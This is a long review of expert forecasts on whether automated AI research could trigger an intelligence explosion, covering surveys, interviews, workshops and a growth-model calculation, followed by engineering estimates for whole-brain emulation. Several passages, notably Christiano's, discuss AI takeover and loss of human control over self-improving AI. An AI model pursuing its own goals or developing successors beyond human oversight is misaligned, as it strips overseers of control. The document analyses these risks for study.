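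In the main text, Grace and colleagues conclude from all the takeoff questions together that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. This is a better summary than the caption because it takes into account the questions that did ask about events.

### Two years and thirty years after HLMI

Those questions had the same form as Müller and Bostrom's. One asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 20 percent for two years and 80 percent for 30 years, which suggests that most respondents thought a dramatic speedup was likely within 30 years but not within two.

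The other question asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence. The median respondent gave this a 10 percent chance within two years of HLMI, half the median answer for a dramatic acceleration of technology. Many respondents presumably thought that AI could speed up technology without first becoming superintelligent. A very large number of human-level AI researchers might be enough to do this.

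Neither question covers the five-year period in the intelligence-explosion argument. A smooth curve through the medians at two and 30 years gives about a 35 percent chance of dramatically faster technological progress within five years of HLMI, and about a 20 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI in that time. These interpolations are rough, but they suggest that the typical respondent considered a rapid takeoff less likely than an answer of "about even" on the argument implies.

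These answers could understate the chance of a rapid takeoff because they cover only the period after HLMI. In the 2023 survey, HLMI meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. This includes physical work, and AI might automate AI research years before it could rewire a house. In that case, an intelligence explosion could come before HLMI and even cause it. A researcher who expected this might give a low chance of further dramatic acceleration after HLMI, because most of the acceleration would already have happened.

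Most respondents probably did not picture a long gap of this kind. The combined forecast in 2023 gave even odds that AI could install the wiring in a new home within 17 years, and that it could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19. AI researchers tended to see work like their own as unusually hard to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other category. Even so, the combined forecast put HLMI in 2047, about five years after the machine-learning paper, which leaves enough time for a rapid takeoff.

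The 2023 survey also bears on the debate about bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade if one input to AI research had been half as plentiful. Respondents thought progress would have slowed the most if the cost of computing had fallen only about half as much, on a logarithmic scale. They thought halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

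Those two inputs would have to drive a software intelligence explosion. If the respondents were right about the past, large numbers of automated researchers might achieve less than the growth models imply. But the respondents rated all five inputs as important. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped all progress. And the effect of halving the number of researchers is weak evidence about the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

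### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, covers its main forecasts and methods. The combined forecast for HLMI had moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042. Neither AI Impacts' announcement nor Portfolio's article reports results on the intelligence-explosion argument or the two years after HLMI, or indicates whether the survey repeated those questions.

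An earlier date for HLMI does not imply a faster takeoff. Between 2016 and 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, while the median chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI stayed at 20 percent. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' minds about when AI would reach human level but not about how fast it would progress afterward. Rounding may also have hidden small changes of opinion, since people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 10 or 20 percent.

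Any answers about takeoff in the fourth survey would predate the 2026 measurements of AI R&D, such as Anthropic's automation index and METR's assessment of the company.

### How much the surveys can show

AI Impacts received responses from 15 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The results could be far off if those who did not respond think differently about takeoff. Suppose 53 percent of respondents found the argument at least about as likely to be right as wrong, but only 40 percent of the others would have. At the 2023 response rate, the figure for everyone contacted would then be 42 percent.

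Grace and colleagues tried to avoid drawing more responses from people with strong views about AI risk by describing the survey only vaguely in their invitations and offering each participant $50. They also looked for signs of bias in who responded and found none that would change the results much. This makes a large bias less likely, but they could not check what the people who never replied thought about takeoff.

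Few people answered each question, but this is a less serious problem. Grace, who defends the surveys' methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, assigned the questions at random, so the 299 people who judged the argument in 2023 should resemble the other participants. The small sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. Still, it would be wrong to report the takeoff figures as the opinion of 2,778 researchers.

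Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These employees see how much AI helps with AI research, which gives them better evidence on the first step of the argument. But their careers, and often their money, are tied to rapid progress, so their answers might not be more accurate.

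The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's answers gave even odds of HLMI in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Forecasts also differed when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but that they could take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing.

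The takeoff questions used only one format, which fixes the number of years after HLMI, at two and 30, and asks for a probability. For the arrival of HLMI itself, this format produced later forecasts than fixing the probability and asking for the number of years. If it has the same effect on takeoff forecasts, researchers might give considerably faster ones when asked how many years after HLMI there would be a 50 percent chance of superintelligence existing. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers.

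AI researchers also have no special skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and they seem to have been too cautious about how soon AI would improve. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, only 14 months apart, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Such a large revision suggests that the 2022 respondents had not expected the progress made in between. Forecasts for individual tasks changed less: the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

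Some of those shorter forecasts can already be compared with events. In 2023, the combined forecast gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. By 2026, Anthropic's agents were designing and running their own experiments on training language models, so this forecast was somewhat too late. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote complete machine-learning papers 16 years before the date forecast for high-quality ones, but the papers were poor.

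Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a better way to check people's judgement. It compares predictions about a single year of AI progress, collected by the website AI Digest, with what happened. No one can do this yet for forecasts of the two years after HLMI. A tendency to expect milestones too late is a reason to distrust the surveys' dates, but it does not show that researchers also underestimate the speed of takeoff. Someone who misjudges how soon AI will automate AI research could still be right that a shortage of chips will then slow progress.

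### The METR and Forecasting Research Institute pilot

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study with a more precise question. They recruited eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who were not AI specialists but had unusually good records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

METR wanted to know whether AI that matched top human researchers would speed up AI progress at least threefold. To give forecasters something they could estimate, it measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

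The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding threshold. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that total in two years.

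The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up that much. They thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached various milestones. The answers show which kinds of evidence the forecasters would find convincing:

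- If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters.
- If AI outperformed humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, neither group would change its forecast much. Many already expected AI to do this by 2027.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human AI researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some of the superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

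METR concludes that month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, because the gap between their medians falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But nearly all of that change comes from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly moves, which is strange if they consider such projects an important step towards automated research. Perhaps most of them already expected AI to complete these projects, or perhaps the result is due to chance in a small sample. With eight people, the median is the average of the fourth- and fifth-highest answers, so one or two people changing their answers can shift it.

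The experts distinguished sharply between AI that succeeds at long projects and AI that can replace researchers, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. So a good result on a test like the one by Kirgis and colleagues would not, by itself, persuade most of them that a threefold acceleration was coming.

The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on the rest of the world. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical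 limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

METR calls these results only suggestive. Five of the eight experts had a degree in an AI-related field or had done machine-learning research, and all eight had experience forecasting AI trends. People who choose to forecast AI trends may be more inclined than other AI researchers to expect dramatic change, as the conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were.

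The experts' estimates may also be out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who foresee an AI takeover used to think the worst was perhaps a decade away, but now fear it within the next few years. The magazine considers METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. A doubling in the speed of progress at one company is still well short of the pilot's threshold, which requires progress three times as fast for two years. The comparison is also loose, because METR measured progress in test scores, not effective compute, and used a later baseline than 2018 to 2024.

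The pilot's question has a deadline, unlike the surveys' questions about the years after HLMI. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so forecasters will know within a few years whether the acceleration happened by the deadline.

### LEAP's scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to survey the same experts repeatedly. Most of the panel's forecasts concern what AI will be able to do by a certain date, but one question also relates to speed, with scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

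*Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the average expert gives the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent. A commenter objected that this probably misreports the answers. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. An average answer of 23 percent could mean the experts see a 23 percent chance of everyone agreeing that progress was rapid. It could also mean they are sure progress will be slower and expect 23 percent of their colleagues to disagree.

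## Interviews, workshops and signed statements

Interviews and workshops reach far fewer people than surveys, but they let researchers explain what they had in mind, which a percentage alone does not show.

### Field and colleagues' interviews

Field and colleagues spoke to 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They had invited 182, so about one in seven accepted. They found seven through the literature, eight through workshops at the major machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

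Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Most of the group therefore accepted that a feedback loop of self-improvement could exist and disagreed about how strong it would be. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. A researcher who mentions such a limit may still expect explosive growth until a shortage of chips ends it.

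Fifteen interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. Consistent with this view, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested the following year were poor at judging when to give up an idea.

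The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds. One company researcher proposed watching for AI that could do 40-hour tasks, which seemed to be about five doublings of task length away. The researcher assumed four months per doubling, so AI would reach that length around spring 2027. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more by spring 2026, is well ahead of that schedule. Another researcher, at a large technology company, would come closer to expecting an intelligence explosion if AI got better at judging research ideas in fields it had not trained on. Anthropic's tests of Claude's research judgement show improvement, but only on the company's own kind of work.

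### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's job.

People who have worked at AI companies think academics have not seen enough of AI's progress. One former company researcher said that staff remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and which objections turned out to be false. A current company researcher said that company leaders encourage discussion of such questions, while academics worry about losing funding if they raise them. Some academics partly agreed, including a PhD student who said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university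 risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

The sceptics' explanation is that investors reward companies for big promises, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. Decades of failed predictions about AI have also made universities wary. Company researchers themselves added that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the leading companies.

This last point makes agreement within the companies weaker evidence. If believers move to companies and doubters stay at universities, the two groups will disagree even if they see the same data. They also see different data, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The four researchers who had left a leading company might help show whether the disagreement comes from who joins the companies or from what they see there. Their views were mixed, though, and four people are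 too few to settle the question.

All 25 also spoke before October 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast that month, and some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

The interview counts are less reliable than they look. The first author alone decided how to group the interviewees' statements. To chart who held which position, the team had Claude classify each speaker from an anonymised transcript, but did not measure how often a second reader would have agreed. In one passage Field and colleagues write that two interviewees clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and in another that all but one accepted that it was possible. Some of the personal contacts came from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study, so people who already worried about automated research may be over-represented. The interviews are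 most useful for the reasons people gave, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured a consensus.

### Four pictures of automation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the same subject in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants easily talked past each other because they pictured automation in different ways.

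In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold. Tasks that are hard to automate at first are soon automated because everything else is moving so fast. In the "fizzle" picture, AI also takes over more of the work, but the extra research does not improve AI enough to keep the gains compounding, and progress levels off early. Eth and Davidson draw the same distinction with their measure of returns to research, which is above 1 in an explosion and below 1 in a fizzle.

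The third picture is Amdahl's law, in which a few tasks resist automation and slow the whole process. These might include devising entire research programmes or running data centres. The fourth is an "expanding pie", in which the list of tasks grows because each time AI takes over one kind of work, researchers find that further progress needs another kind that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. One test of this picture is whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

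Toner and colleagues doubt that data on automation will settle which view is right, because each camp can explain results that seem to go against it. At the time of the workshop, AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the AI to the computer and predict quick improvement once engineers fixed it. Someone who expects fast progress might also point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A sceptic could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

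Such explanations can be tested, because each implies a prediction. The first fails if engineers fix the software and AI still cannot use a computer, and the second fails if AI starts to do well on vaguely specified research. An obstacle that nobody has reached yet is harder to assess, because until then the evidence looks the same as if the obstacle did not exist. The evidence could therefore show steady automation right up to the point where an explosion either starts or stalls.

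Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is.

### From AI research to everything else

Some participants thought it was obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things too. Others expected that each new field would require a costly effort to gather data. Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to questions about sample efficiency and serial experimentation.

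Sample efficiency is how well an AI system learns a new task from limited data. AI companies have plenty of records of how people do AI research, but far fewer of how people run a steelworks or treat a rare disease. An AI that could learn such work from a handful of examples, as a trained person can, might move quickly from AI research into the rest of the economy. If it needed many thousands, somebody would have to collect them first.

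Serial experiments take time because researchers need the results of one to plan the next. If developing a battery material takes ten rounds of tests, each lasting two months, the work takes 20 months. A million AI researchers might design better tests and need fewer rounds, but they could not plan the second round properly before the first had finished. Accurate simulations would help more. If they replaced eight of the ten rounds, the physical tests would take four months. Automated laboratories, which materials scientists have begun to use, could also shorten each round.

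If AI turns out to be sample-efficient and simulation works well in many fields, an intelligence explosion inside an AI company could affect the outside world almost at once. If not, the effects would be delayed, which might give governments time to respond. The delay may also vary by field. For example, attacking computer networks requires little physical experimentation, while testing a drug on patients requires a lot.

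### The paper by Chan and colleagues

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues claimed that an intelligence explosion is possible. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Unlike the definition that Field and colleagues read out, this one does not require the process to run without people. It still requires a faster pace than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, at which two years of progress take one year.

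The argument rests on the usual feedback loop between better AI and a larger automated workforce. To estimate how large this workforce could be, Chan and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. They divided this by the about 500,000 tokens that models produced in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The result is 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

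This estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens for a day's work, the same computers could do the work of only 20,000 researchers. That is still more than the thousands of people leading AI companies employ.

The workforce would also grow as software improved. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of given ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after about two years at the slower rate, or about eight months at the faster one. But part of the fall comes from better hardware, which would not help in a software intelligence explosion.

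Chan and colleagues mostly consider the familiar bottlenecks, but they also discuss a shortage of training data. They expect internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Computers can check work in AI research in a similar way, but they may not be able to do so in biology.

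### The calculation in the appendix

The paper's most specific claim is that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck got in the way. Chan and colleagues get there with the same growth equation that Ord uses:

growth rate of software = c × A^(λ−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, λ is the effect of adding researchers, β is how much harder ideas become to find, and c is a constant. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current rate, then nine doublings take 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

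The weakest estimate is the λ value of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The table uses lower values of λ but keeps research returns (λ divided by β) at the paper's average of 1.39.

| λ | β | Pace with twice the researchers | Each doubling of software | Progress is ten times faster after |
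| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 2.6 times as fast | takes 24% less time than the last | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 2 times as fast | takes 18% less time than the last | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.4 times as fast | takes 9% less time than the last | 44 months |

All three rows end in an explosion, but the slowest takes more than two years longer. In the first row, the equation gives infinitely good software after 19 months, only two months after progress becomes ten times faster, so it must stop describing reality at about the time its results become dramatic. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, and that the models break down at the extreme because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

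The calculation starts at today's pace, as though millions of automated researchers would at first achieve no more than the present staff. If the pace instead jumped sharply at the start, the tenfold mark would come sooner than calculated.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of research returns are uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Like Eth and Davidson, they note that rapid growth in computing power probably made the estimates too high, and that leaving out improvements made after the main training run probably made them too low. They also counted researchers by the names on published papers, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

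The paper concludes that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence, and that the stakes justify urgent attention. It gives no probability, so someone could sign that conclusion whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 90 percent.

### Christiano's change of view

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train modern chatbots, and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. For years he was the best-known defender of the view that takeoff would be slow, by his own economic definition.

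Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of a rapid acceleration leading to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he added that six months of fully automated research could then bring more algorithmic progress than there has been since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly a decade ago. Research would have to move about 18 times as fast as its average over that period.

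In a November 2026 podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, this is close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. But the timing also affects the speed. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's old definition, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

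He gave other numbers in a series of lectures that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. A takeover, unlike a takeoff, means that AI systems pursuing their own goals hold the power that humans hold today. Someone who trusted developers to keep control could think a rapid takeoff very likely and a takeover unlikely. Christiano also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply such a probability, and that any figure was a subjective opinion.

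One of his reasons comes from mathematics. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that AI brought more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that it also attracts far more money and attention.

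A computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, but testing a new way of training AI requires experiments on expensive chips. AI's progress in mathematics shows that it can go from weak to very strong in a field within a few years, which is evidence against the view that automating research will be slow. This is only weak evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips once research is automated.

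### Reactions to METR's report

In the same month, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected AI that could do all of AI research better than humans in about 2030. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes him as now expecting it in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

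Others, including some who work at AI companies, were unconvinced. Dean Ball, who recently joined OpenAI, describes their objections in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind complained that Anthropic's redactions left the report without enough rigour, or argued that spending on computing power had grown even faster than the models had improved. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the sceptics could still be right about spending, because companies also buy chips to run experiments and the AI that helps their researchers.

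Ball considers much of the discussion of recursive self-improvement extreme and oversimplified. He thinks that developers have long used AI to help build AI, and that the real, narrower danger is letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. He adds that the people who fear an intelligence explosion have been right about a lot so far.

The futurist and author Ramez Naam disputes the size of the effect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Others have found a much smaller shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would need to be a little under twice as strong if AI has made engineers four times as productive, and about three and a half times as strong if it has only doubled their productivity. Naam warns that he could be wrong,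 since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up his other arguments. He wrote in September that AI could still automate only short stretches of research, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has since weakened the second point, although its estimate depends on unreleased models from one company. In another essay that Noahpinion describes, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an economic case. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each further step has taken more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly agree, but they think the number of automated researchers will grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

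80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Even a change of mind this striking may not extend to takeoff, since someone can be newly impressed by coding tools and still doubt that AI will soon improve itself without help.

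### What a signature shows

In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read the letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. But a signatory could expect full automation to take ten years and still want the tools to be ready.

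The letter and the paper by Chan and colleagues show that concern about an intelligence explosion is no longer a fringe position, since Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist have put their names to a paper that takes it seriously. The two texts do not show how common the view is, because nobody has published how many people read them and declined to sign.

The paper's 22 authors also do not provide 22 independent judgements, because several of them produced the evidence that it assesses. Davidson and Eth wrote the analysis of research returns that much of the field relies on, Davidson and Anton Korinek helped write the theoretical work on overcoming bottlenecks, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's account of how much of its code AI writes. Jeff Clune worked on the automated system whose paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, which the authors cite as an early proof of concept.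 It is normal for specialists to cite their own work, but a reader who has already counted these studies should not count them again when their authors sign a joint paper.

Commercial interest makes company employees' statements harder to interpret. Lermen (2026), in a preprint on recursive self-improvement, advises reading commercial laboratories' public statements in context, and cites forecasts by Pachocki and Clark as examples. A company that says it will soon automate AI research, or warns that its product might be dangerously powerful, is telling investors that the product is about to become far more valuable.

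However, Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider placing outside auditors in AI companies, requiring reports on automated research and limiting how quickly AI may improve. These measures would cost the companies money and reduce their independence. Pachocki and Clark have less to gain from recommending them than from predicting rapid progress. Their support is therefore better evidence that they take the risk seriously than their forecasts are that automation is near. This evidence is not conclusive, since strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors. Critics who have spent years telling readers not to expect an intelligence explosion also have reputations at stake.

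Forecasts with dates and probabilities are more informative than signatures because events can count against them. Clark gives a 60 percent chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028, and Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Even these forecasts will be hard to score. Christiano's assumes that nobody slows down, so if AI companies or governments slowed AI development in 2027, the absence of superintelligence that November would not show whether he had been right.

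## Engineering analyses of whole-brain emulation

The standard technical reference on mind uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covers the same topics and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

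### How much detail is enough

An emulator that runs an old computer's software on a modern one reproduces what the old processor and memory did, but not the electric currents inside the chips. This works because the old machine's logic does not depend on small variations in those currents, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so nobody can predict its large movements without modelling the small ones.

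The roadmap assumes that the brain has a cut-off of this kind somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions. If it has none, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. Experimenters have changed an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so the cut-off probably can't be much coarser than single cells. No one knows whether it is much finer.

Chaos is a related problem, since a tiny error in the model could grow until the emulation did something the original brain would not have done. But a living brain is noisy and would not behave exactly the same way twice either, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation behave in ways the original might have.

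They list 11 possible levels of detail. The table shows the eight for which they estimated both the memory and the computing speed needed to emulate a human brain in real time. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, an exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 0.05 petabytes | 10^15 |
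| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 8 petabytes | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10 petabytes | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 exabyte | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10 exabytes | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of groups of proteins | 100 exabytes | 10^27 |
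| 9 | Also where in the cell these groups are | 1 zettabyte | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310,000 zettabytes | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable". The inputs they give for level 4 multiply to 10^19 operations per second, not the 10^18 they list.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Even within the majority's range, the computing power needed increases by a factor of ten million from level 4 to level 6.

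Later research has not much narrowed the uncertainty about which biological details matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the question as central and unresolved. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists now believe human emulation is "a matter of when, not if". That is more confident than the evidence allows, since nobody has shown that there is a level of detail below which an emulation can ignore the brain's biology.

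### Scanning and storage

The thinnest nerve fibres, and the necks of the small spines where many connections sit, are about 50 nanometres across. Following them reliably requires a microscope resolution of about 5 nanometres in at least two directions. The roadmap uses blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues use cubes 10 nanometres on a side, which have about the same volume.

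A human brain of 1.2 litres contains about 1.2 × 10^21 cubes measuring 10 nanometres on a side. At one byte per cube, a scan would fill 1.2 zettabytes. A mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre contains 5 × 10^17 cubes, and its scan would fill half an exabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per cube, so their figures are about twice as high. Resolution affects the size of the scan more than the number of bytes per cube does, because halving the side of each cube multiplies the number of cubes by eight.

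A finished level 4 emulation could take up 8 petabytes, about 150,000 times less than the scan, because it would record cells and connections rather than images of them. Software could extract the cells from each batch of images and then delete the images, but researchers might later need something the software had ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe keeping the physical brain slices as a library, so that researchers can return to any part of them with a microscope. One recent compression method shrinks electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing of cells.

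Imaging speed is a bigger obstacle. The type of electron microscope the roadmap favours sweeps a beam across a very thin slice of tissue and records the image point by point. In 2008, a single beam recorded about a million points per second, so imaging ten cubic millimetres of brain would have taken about 200 years. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined using a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each to image only the most intricate tenth of a human brain at full resolution, which would take less than four years. They thought a thousand-beam microscope might exist within ten years.

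Zanichelli and colleagues describe one project as a test for larger brains. It uses two 91-beam microscopes and aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain over five years. They estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would require 40 to 50 such microscopes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of 20 microscopes running for about five years, at an imaging cost of $200 million to $300 million.

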